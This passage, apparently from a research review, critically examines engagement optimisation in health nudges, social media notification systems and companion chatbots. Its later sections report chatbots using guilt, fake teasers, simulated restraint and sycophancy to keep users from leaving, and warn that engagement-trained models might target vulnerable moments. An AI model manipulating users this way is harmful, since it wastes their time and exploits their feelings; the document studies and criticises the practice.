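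CueZen also reports that its nudges were "very well received". People opened 13.1% of them, compared with about 4% for the programme's earlier messages. Users rated 11.7% of the opened nudges useful and 1.9% not useful, and left the rest unrated. They therefore rated only about 1.5% of all the nudges sent as useful, and people who dislike notifications may ignore them.

A good rating also does not show that something helped. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways for 25 trainee therapists to review their practice sessions. The trainees rated one of them the most useful, but after using it they asked fewer strong questions in the next session, as measured by the software. Louie and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have been trying other techniques that the software did not score.

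### Why people who open more nudges walk more

People who opened none of CueZen's nudges averaged 2,491 steps a day, compared with 3,213 for those who opened one, 3,588 for those who opened two, and 4,445 for those who opened three or more. Chiam and colleagues call this a "dose response relationship", a medical term that implies the nudges caused the extra steps.

However, people chose how many nudges to open. Someone who already walks a lot has more reason to look at a walking app and open its messages. Walking can also come before the nudge, since some nudges congratulate people on steps they have already taken.

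People who opened no nudges walked at least 400 steps less than people who received none, who averaged 2,909 steps in one programme group and 3,827 in the other. If opening nudges explained the pattern, people who opened none should have walked about as much as people who received none. The difference suggests that less active people were less likely to open nudges in the first place. People who opened three or more nudges also walked nearly 2,000 steps more than people who opened none, which is about eleven times the larger of the two gains found by comparing people who were nudged with people who were not.

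### What personalisation adds

CueZen compared its nudges with no nudges, so the test doesn't show whether messages chosen by AI worked better than messages chosen at random. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care Communication* describes the DIAMANTE trial, which allows that comparison. For six months, one group received only a weekly text asking about their mood. A second also received two randomly chosen messages a day about their steps and the value of exercise, and a third received daily messages chosen by reinforcement learning. Gazi and colleagues include DIAMANTE among recent trials in which reinforcement learning "has shown promise", but add that problems still limit its wider use.

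Research on health assistants that use language models is at an earlier stage. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of an assistant that combines a language model with reinforcement learning to get adults to move more.

### Other people's goals, volunteers and short trials

A health goal may belong to the provider more than to the user. *Personalized Mobile App–Based Messaging and Step Tracking for Improving Walking Behavior*, a trial with 174 Korean adults, measured success against a weekly goal of 25,000 steps. One NudgeRank template refers to "your goal of 10,000 steps per day", although the people in CueZen's test averaged fewer than 4,000.

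People joined these programmes voluntarily, and everyone in the Drink Less trials had said they wanted to drink less. That is a good reason to send them prompts, but it doesn't justify any particular target. Someone with arthritis may want to reach the shops without pain, and a system rewarded for steps would count a long, painful walk as a success. An app could avoid this by asking people what they want and measuring whether they achieve it.

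Most of the evidence also comes from people who volunteered for a trial or already used a health app. The randomised comparisons are still fair, because both groups contain the same kind of people. Volunteers are fairly similar to people who would install such an app by choice, but the results are a much poorer guide to what would happen if an employer or insurer enrolled people automatically.

The trials were short, too, while the health benefits of walking more or drinking less build up over years. CueZen's results are somewhat reassuring, since nudged users were significantly ahead in steps in all 12 weeks and in exercise in 10 of them. The larger Drink Less trial lasted six months. Neither trial tested whether people keep up the change once the prompts stop.

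Longer trials lose data because people stop wearing their trackers or answering questions. HeartSteps II followed overweight but otherwise healthy adults in Southern California for a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from only ten of them, selected partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing. People who keep records this complete for a year are probably more committed than most, and may respond differently to prompts.

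## How social platforms set the number of notifications

HeartSteps limits its prompts because each one seems to make the next less effective. Social networks have the same problem on a far larger scale, but they measure success in visits rather than steps. Their older systems predicted whether a person would click on a notification and sent those most likely to be clicked. By 2022, LinkedIn, Twitter and Instagram had all described systems that estimate whether sending a notification is better than sending nothing.

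### From clicks to added visits

Instagram sends users a daily digest of stories to watch. Meta used to skip a digest if the predicted chance of a click was too low. This raised the click rate, but many digests went to active users who would have seen the stories anyway.

To measure what a digest adds, Meta ran an experiment that dropped each eligible one with a probability of 50%. It then trained a model on the results to estimate the difference for each user:

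u = P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

In an invented example, Ana clicks on 30% of her Instagram digests and Ben clicks on 8% of his. Ana opens the app on 95% of days with a digest and 94% of days without one, while Ben opens it on 26% of days with a digest and 20% of days without one. A system that uses predicted clicks to decide who gets digests would prioritise Ana, even though 100 digests give her one extra active day and give Ben six.

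When Meta chose whether to send a digest based on how much activity it would add, it sent substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement, though it gave no figures for either. People like Ana are probably better off. Ben's case is less clear, because someone trying to use Instagram less would look just like him in the data.

LinkedIn had a similar rule, which Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) used as their baseline in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*. LinkedIn divided the increase in the chance of a visit by the chance without a notification, and sent the notification if the result exceeded a threshold. Ben's result would be 30% and Ana's about 1%. With a threshold of zero, LinkedIn would send a notification whenever it made a visit even slightly more likely, which Yuan and colleagues expected to annoy people and reduce their visits in the long run.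 The threshold therefore had to account for all the later effects of a notification, and finding a good one took one to three weeks of live testing.

### LinkedIn's choice between sending and waiting

Yuan and colleagues replaced the threshold with reinforcement learning. Their system handles messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary, and works through each person's queue every few hours:

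1. It reads the person's "state", which includes their last visit, their visits over the past week, the notifications they have recently received and the number waiting.
2. It either sends the top message or puts it back in the queue.
3. It records a reward if the person visits LinkedIn before the next decision.

The software learns to choose the action with the higher expected total of present and future rewards:

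R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

As in HeartSteps, γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a visit ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

Yuan and colleagues rewarded their system only for visits, though they note that LinkedIn could also subtract from the reward when a person disables notifications. Counting only visits still gives the system some incentive to send fewer notifications, since people who mute LinkedIn will probably visit less later. But they trained and tested the system on single weeks, which they describe as a limitation.

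Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to urgent messages and used a broader reward:

reward = a × visits + b × predicted clicks − c × notifications sent

Unlike Douyin's penalty, the last term applies to every message. LinkedIn chooses the weights a, b and c to suit its long-term goals. A high c protects people's attention, but c doesn't measure how much an interruption bothers them.

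Both LinkedIn teams trained their software on logs, because a half-trained system could pester real users. But software trained this way can overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the logs. In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues, only 38 of 128 trained versions did better than the policy that had collected the data. Prabhakar and colleagues reduced the problem with "conservative" training, which lowers the estimated value of those actions.

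| LinkedIn test, compared with the existing system | Visits | Notifications | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | +0.30% | −3.49% | +4.53% |
| Prabhakar and colleagues, ordinary training | No significant change | +7.72% | −7.79% |
| Prabhakar and colleagues, conservative training | +0.24% | −1.73% | +2.26% |

With ordinary training, LinkedIn sent nearly 8% more notifications and lost 0.69% of its weekly users. With conservative training, it sent fewer notifications and gained 0.18% in weekly users, and the company adopted that version for everyone. People also "unfollowed" notifications 4.37% less often in the test by Yuan and colleagues, who attribute this mainly to the lower volume. People may therefore not have liked the remaining notifications any better.

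### Twitter's test of sending less

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to stop Twitter's system from sending every notification it could, by modelling how each one affects the next. The researchers counted how many notifications in a row a person had opened or ignored, and found that people who had just ignored several were less likely than usual to open another. Twitter could not tell how much of this the notifications had caused, because a person who only opens notifications at weekends will ignore a run of them every week, whatever Twitter does. The team therefore tried versions that treated 20%, 40% or 60% of the correlation as causal.

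Suppose Twitter has a weak notification to send today and a better one tomorrow, which the person has a 20% chance of opening. If they ignore today's notification, the chance that they open tomorrow's drops to 16%. An opening tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as one today.

- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.180.
- Sending a message with a 3% chance today is worth 0.03 + 0.9 × (0.97 × 0.16 + 0.03 × 0.20), or 0.175, so it is better to wait.
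- With a 5% chance today, sending is worth 0.196, so it is better to send.

The break-even point is about 3.5%. Twitter's software calculated such thresholds for six types of user and for every run of opened or ignored messages.

In a 33-day live test, Twitter compared each method with its existing filter, which dropped messages with a low predicted chance of being opened.

| Method | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
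|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, same daily limit | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| No filter, daily limit raised by two | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Learned thresholds, 20% causal | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Learned thresholds, 40% causal | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Learned thresholds, 60% causal | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues prefer the 20% version, which beat the old filter on every measure. But Twitter gained more daily users when it removed the filter and sent more notifications, even in a test designed to run long enough to catch delayed harm. The number of people who kept notifications switched on did not change significantly in any group, partly because few people change that setting in a month.

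The conference poster *Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, adds a version tuned to focus on the types of user for whom the method worked well. It raised daily active users by 2.3% and sent 17.95% more notifications. That gain in users is about five times what Twitter got from removing the filter, which sent a similar number of notifications, so it needs more explanation than the poster gives. Still, reinforcement learning evidently does not favour sending fewer notifications for its own sake. It sends as many as the reward justifies, and Twitter rewarded it for opened notifications. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that people who open a notification do not necessarily get anything from it.

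### Facebook's year-long test

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes an experiment of more than a year in which Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications for some users. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group.

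Most companies' A/B tests last two weeks or less. A test of that length could easily have led Facebook to reject the change.

Changes to content quality have produced similar reversals. When Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but within three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

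Most of the workshop's participants thought that such reversals are rare and that the published literature overstates them because they make interesting stories. In a review of 200 Netflix tests, the right decision after two weeks was still the right one after two months in 95% of cases. So Facebook's result is not a good reason to expect every platform to gain by sending fewer notifications. But two months may be too short to detect an effect that takes a year to appear, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the long tests that exist are not a representative sample.

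Notifications can also distort the short-term measures that companies use to predict long-term use. Suppose people who are active a week after joining tend to be active two months later. If a company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active at one week, but not necessarily at two months. One workshop participant gave this as an example of "metric gaming".

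### What platforms have described since 2025

LinkedIn has since replaced its 2022 method. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses between sending a push notification, making a quieter update to the badge on the app's icon, and doing nothing. The software learns what level of visits and clicks usually follows in a given situation, and engineers set the target level, such as the 70th percentile. In week-long tests, visits rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68% compared with the older reinforcement-learning system.

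At Douyin, the self-scheduling system also spaced notifications out. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of notifications arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 36%, while the share arriving three to six hours later nearly tripled. They also compared two ways of estimating a message's future value. Learning directly from the rewards in old logs quickly raised active days, but the gain faded almost to nothing, whereas the gain lasted when the system estimated value by assuming that all later decisions would be good.

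Facebook predicts how likely a person is to turn off push notifications, based partly on how many notifications of the same type they have clicked, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. PPC Land's *Instagram deploys diversity aware notification framework to boost engagement* reports that Instagram plans to penalise new notifications more heavily as a person receives more of them, especially similar ones in quick succession. That would go further than Duolingo's penalty, which applies only to repeats of the same template.

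These changes should reduce bursts of notifications, but the measures of success have changed little. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a new way to choose which videos to feature in Kuaishou's notifications. The first version raised daily active users by 0.126%, clicks by 0.998% and time in the app by 0.095%.

### How use can rise without benefit

A platform might argue that people who keep coming back for years must benefit from using it. Long-run tests do find that engagement-based ranking brings people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that when several platforms gave some users a mostly chronological feed, those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return, and that the difference lasted for months or years.

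*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how engagement figures can mislead even a platform that wants to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest has emptied it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

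Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform and knows when it has had enough. But after each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self will take another one before the reflective self can act. They call this pull "moreishness".

Take someone who already wants to leave. The chance that they consume at least one more item is p, the chance of at least two more is p², and so on. The expected number of extra items is therefore:

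p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

This is one extra item at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.9. The extra items have no value to the reflective self, and they take time the person could have spent on something else.

Before that point, the person may have enjoyed themselves. If q is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another, it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each is worth v and costs W in lost time, so the whole visit has a net benefit of:

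(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

Suppose someone wants five videos on average, each worth 2 to them, and each video costs 1 in lost time.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, the person watches 80% more but benefits 80% less. They still visit because the benefit is above zero. Visits get longer and the platform loses no users until p passes 0.83, when the person abruptly quits. If a platform can change only p, use is highest at the setting where the user gets no net benefit.

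Moreish content isn't always worse for people, since whatever makes it hard to put down may also make it more enjoyable. If the value of each video in the example rises with p, from 2 at p = 0 towards 2.8 as p approaches 1, the benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5. Up to that point, more use means happier users. Beyond it, use keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where the benefit is zero. A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot tell whether it has passed the peak.

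The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p for any real platform. They also assume that the reflective self decides whether to visit, which makes a return visit fairly good evidence that the person expects some benefit. Notifications weaken that evidence because people can tap an alert on impulse. Return visits are therefore a worse guide to benefit when LinkedIn or Twitter prompts them than when people open an app unprompted.

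### What happens when people use less

Experiments in which people give up a platform test its value more directly. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and they reported higher well-being, but they knew less about the news.

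A larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, covered the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026). They compared people who stayed off a platform for six weeks with people who stayed off for only the first week. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

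PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the effects of quitting were equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". They estimated that the benefit was about a fifth as large as that of an average psychological treatment, such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy.

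These are small average gains, and they come from giving up the whole platform, including messages from friends, so they don't show what would happen if Facebook only sent fewer notifications. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use proves how much the platform improves people's lives.

In the 2018 experiment, people also used Facebook much less after their month's break from it. Part of their earlier use may have been habit, which the break weakened, or some people may have discovered that they missed Facebook less than they expected. Either way, how much they had used it before was a poor guide to how much they wanted to use it.

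A person can be happy with a habit, so having one does not necessarily mean they lack self-control. Researchers can measure self-control problems by letting people restrict their own future use. A person who always does what they think best gains nothing from a limit, so if people choose one and it changes their behaviour, some of their earlier use was probably against their own wishes. Patterson's trial of a daily limit on distracting websites came close to this test, but the students had volunteered and already wanted to cut down, so the result cannot show how common the problem is.

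People may also misjudge how much they use their phones. Sarker, Dey and Mukta (2025), in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use*, surveyed 109 undergraduates, of whom 70% felt they used their phones too much. Sixteen of the students then completed a three-week experiment, and ten of those used their phones more each day than they had estimated. Kleinberg's model assumes that people foresee how long they will get stuck and stay away if a visit isn't worth it. Someone who underestimates that time may keep coming back when it isn't worth it, and the platform would never see the sudden departure that might have warned it.

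In the second week of the experiment, the students received notifications about how long they had spent in each app. Their average phone use fell by 6%, from about 41.4 hours a week to 39.0, then rose to 42.4 in the third week, when the notifications stopped. The evidence is weak because there was no control group and 17 of the 33 original volunteers did not complete the study, but it suggests that such notifications can help people use their phones less, at least while they keep receiving them.

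Switching notifications off does not reliably reduce distraction. In a trial by Eddington and colleagues, some programming students took no fewer breaks when their notifications were blocked, perhaps because they feared missing something. People who have muted their phones can't assume that silence means nothing has happened, so they have to check. Batching, in which an app delivers its notifications together at set times, might avoid this because people would know when to expect the next update. A platform could test batching by randomly assigning some users to it, then asking them a few weeks later whether they want to keep it.

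## Companion chatbots that hold users back at goodbye

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or characters to talk to. Replika, Character.ai and their rivals earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they benefit when conversations last longer. Many users say goodbye to the chatbot before they close the app, and its reply can prompt them to stay. Facebook and LinkedIn, by contrast, mostly use notifications to reach people who have already left.

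De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots reply to goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. They also found one in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

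Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that more involved users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. Their method may explain part of the increase, since they searched whole conversations and a long one has more places for a stray "bye" to appear. A company can detect many farewells with just a list of words.

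### What the apps replied

For the main audit, the researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four rounds of casual messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers read and classified each reply. The paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but no human user was trying to leave, and only the companions' replies came from real products.

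| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving is neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
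| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot continues as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

Flourish, run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The paper's first version put the share at 43%, and later versions lowered it to 37%. The share ranged from 59% at PolyBuzz and 57% at Talkie to 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The 37.4% average gives each app equal weight, so it isn't the chance that a typical user will get such a reply.

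De Freitas and colleagues do not know why the apps respond like this. Companies may have instructed their models to delay departures, or training may have produced the behaviour without anyone planning it. Role play could also explain some of it. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend might well grab the user's arm. But the tactics appeared after only four rounds of small talk, and Flourish, also a companion app, lets users leave without them. By Klenk's test, a company also manipulates users if it keeps whichever version of its model keeps them on the app longest.

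### Testing the replies on people

The researchers then ran three online experiments with American adults. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, but the final samples add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to pick one of three farewells and send it. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for extra minutes but didn't mention it beforehand, so nobody had a reason to stay for the money.

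After the chatbot said a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After it said "I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" comes from this increase of 3.37 messages, which is more than 14 times the neutral figure. The multiple is large mainly because people write almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The other four lines added between 0.7 and 1.4 messages each.

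Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave, but a system rewarded for messages would count them all as engagement. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each line, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were going. About 43% of people replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% objected, with comments such as "Sorry that's a little creepy". One person kept reassuring the chatbot while trying to leave.

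Jessie sent the "one more thing" line to everyone in that group, whatever they had been talking about, so the promised news didn't exist until someone asked for it. Susser and colleagues would probably call this manipulative, because the user can't tell that the offer is empty.

In the second experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" line worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. But even 15 minutes is very short, and appeals to guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

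### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

A company could argue that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves, so the researchers asked participants how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much a reply changes a feeling and how much longer people stay if they report more of that feeling. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the reply's effect on staying that the feeling might explain.

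In the second experiment, people who had chatted for 15 minutes averaged 52 out of 100 for curiosity after a neutral goodbye and 68 after the "one more thing" line. Enjoyment was nearly the same, at 58 and 57. The enjoyment result is good evidence against the company's argument because people were randomly assigned to the two replies.

In the first experiment, anger explained some of the extra messages and words but none of the extra time. That fits people who send a quick complaint and leave. Guilt explained none of these increases, but few people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had first used 15 minutes earlier.

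The evidence that curiosity kept people chatting is weaker than it first appears. The line raised curiosity by about 15 points, and each point was associated with roughly 0.4 seconds of extra chatting, or about six seconds in total, compared with the 82 seconds the same line added in the first experiment. Curiosity may explain more than this, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, and those who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment, which makes the two hard to separate. Some people may have replied because they thought it rude not to.

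### What the replies cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company. They read one farewell and one reply, then rated how manipulative the reply was and said whether they would stop using the app. The table shows their answers beside the results of the first experiment.

| Reply | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
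|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

People rated all five lines as more manipulative than the neutral one. But only restraint, neglect and pressing for an answer made them significantly more likely to want to leave the app or warn others about it. Restraint and neglect also made them more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" line did not detectably increase any of these three reactions, and it was by far the most effective at keeping people in the chat.

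This is a problem for the usual remedy of adding guardrails to engagement optimisation. A company that tested all five lines and watched for complaints and lost users would probably drop the arm-grabbing and keep the teaser. Guardrails of this kind miss tactics that waste users' time without making them resentful.

The ratings come from people who read a single exchange with an imaginary app, and many people who say they would leave an app never do. Real users would also see the same trick repeatedly. Duolingo's reminders lost some of their effect with repetition, and "one more thing" might too, at least until the model's wording changed.

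### Other designs that prolong a chat

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) include emotional appeals at goodbye among the 37 dark patterns listed in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. They gathered patterns that researchers had already described in games, shops and social networks, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The list therefore shows what chatbots can do to users but doesn't measure how often they do it. Many of the patterns concern privacy or payment, but several keep people talking.

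A chatbot that finishes every answer with an offer of more can have the same effect as infinite scroll, the social media feed that never ends. Joshi and colleagues observe that ChatGPT and Claude often close with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and that ChatGPT has recently used teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". A follow-up question can help someone who doesn't know what to ask next, but a teaser is harder to defend because the chatbot could have put the information in the answer.

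Replika also has streaks. Users who log in every day for a week earn a reward they can spend on clothes for their companion or furniture for its room. Duolingo's streak at least requires a lesson, whereas logging in to Replika has no value to the user in itself.

Another pattern is the variable reward. People tend to keep returning to something that rewards them unpredictably, as a slot machine does. Chatbots' answers already vary, and a company could exploit this tendency by making them vary more.

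Several patterns depend on simulated feeling. A companion may describe a film it "watched", or express disappointment that the user is leaving. An app called Cute AI begged a user not to "leave cruelly". Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, can also strengthen the bond. Button design can steer users towards staying too. On a ChatGPT pop-up suggesting a break, "Keep chatting" was a large black button, while the option to stop was small text reading "This was helpful".

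The most worrying possibility is a chatbot that learns which appeal works on a particular person, or makes its appeal when they are upset. This would be what Yeung calls a hypernudge, but based on far more intimate data than a log of clicks. Joshi and colleagues have no evidence that companies target vulnerable moments, but they warn that a model optimised for engagement could end up doing so.

They also quote the farewell audit as finding that 21% of replies implied neglect, but that figure is a share of the manipulative replies only. It amounts to about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

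Joshi and colleagues judge patterns by their effect on users, whether or not a designer intended them. This makes sense for language models, since nobody writes their replies line by line, but the standard also covers behaviour that users ask for. Someone who starts a romantic role play wants the character to show feelings. They accept this and recommend requiring users to opt in to role play and simulated emotion. They also recommend natural breaks in conversations, simple exits and summaries of app use. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers reviewed existing literature and did not test whether the measures reduce unwanted use.

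### Whether heavy use is compulsion

Staying on an app for another 82 seconds is not compulsive use. The most direct evidence that some people struggle to cut down comes from what they say themselves.

Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), led an analysis of 334 Reddit entries, from 14 forums, in which people described addictive chatbot use (UBC, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, users wrote that chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, and that they felt distressed without access. The team sorted the accounts into three types: escape through role play, companionship, and an endless pursuit of answers.

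Shen's team attributes much of this to what they call the "AI genie", a chatbot's ability to give people exactly what they want with almost no effort. They also think design is partly to blame. If the genie explanation is right, banning manipulative farewells would have a limited effect, because many people would stay even without being pressed to.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 827 companion users who widely acknowledged a risk of dependency, and another in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. It also covers an analysis of Replika forums that found signs of emotional dependence. Replika may have encouraged this dependence by expressing intense needs and demands, much like the "I exist solely for you" replies in the audit.

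None of this shows how common compulsive use is. People who post about addiction on Reddit are not typical users, and 334 entries can't be used to estimate what percentage of the millions who chat with companions are affected. Survey figures depend on the questionnaire. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders, and warns against treating intensive or habitual use as addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control.

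Addiction scales adapted from alcohol research can easily mislead when applied to chatbots. A translator who works with a chatbot all day might report that she thinks about it often, uses it more than she did last year and is irritable when it goes down. Those answers could look like preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal, even though she might give the same answers about email.

Psychiatrists have been slow to recognise addictions to activities. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that the current American diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, while the World Health Organization's classification includes gambling and gaming disorders. Addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of how researchers define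 problematic use of AI.

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, directly challenges claims of chatbot addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured and concluded that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

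Impram and Szabo define attachment strictly. A person must want to stay close to someone, turn to them in distress, use them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, so turning to a chatbot for reassurance does not qualify by itself. Impram and Szabo think that involvement with these systems varies widely and does not follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

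The review is a useful corrective, but its 12 studies cannot settle the question. The selection wasn't exhaustive, the records of the original search no longer exist, and the literature it covers ends in 2025. A lack of good evidence for a disorder also doesn't rule one out. In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher argues that there is already "strong evidence" that generative AI has addictive properties, but concedes that the science isn't settled.

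The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Someone who keeps trying to give up a companion and keeps failing is using it compulsively, whether or not psychiatrists have a name for the problem. The forum accounts are strong evidence that such people exist. Impram and Szabo object to treating these users' experience as a separate addiction, or as the likely result of growing fond of a chatbot. Researchers could estimate how many people are affected by offering a random sample of companion users a daily limit, as Patterson did with distracting websites, and counting how many accept it and use the app less.

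In 2025, researchers led from the Oxford Internet Institute tested what happens when a model seeks a relationship with its users, for example by befriending or flattering them. Over time, people came to want the relationship-seeking model more but like it less. One would expect this pattern if a habit were continuing after the enjoyment had faded, but it does not prove compulsion, since a person may still think the model is worth their time.

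The Oxford team's explanation starts with how companies train models, which typically rewards a model for winning people's approval in short, separate conversations. People then use the model for months. Warmth that appeals to them in the first conversation may no longer appeal by the fiftieth, and training on single conversations would not detect that.

### Companions and well-being

Companion chatbots might leave people better off even if the habit of using them is hard to give up. Earlier research by De Freitas found that talking to a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That support may matter a lot to someone who has nobody else to talk to late at night.

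Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises an August paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.ai, and 237 of them also shared their chats, which averaged about 100 messages per session. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them that way reported lower well-being.

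Zhang, one of the researchers, compares companion chatbots to a "social snack" that eases loneliness for a while without providing what people need in the long run. In an article from Stanford (2026), the researchers also describe a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to a chatbot, see even less of other people and become lonelier.

That circle is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Unhappy people may seek out companion chatbots, and they might have been unhappier without them. The headline's phrase "may worsen loneliness" therefore overstates the evidence. Zhang and a colleague are now studying which features of the conversations might drive the correlation.

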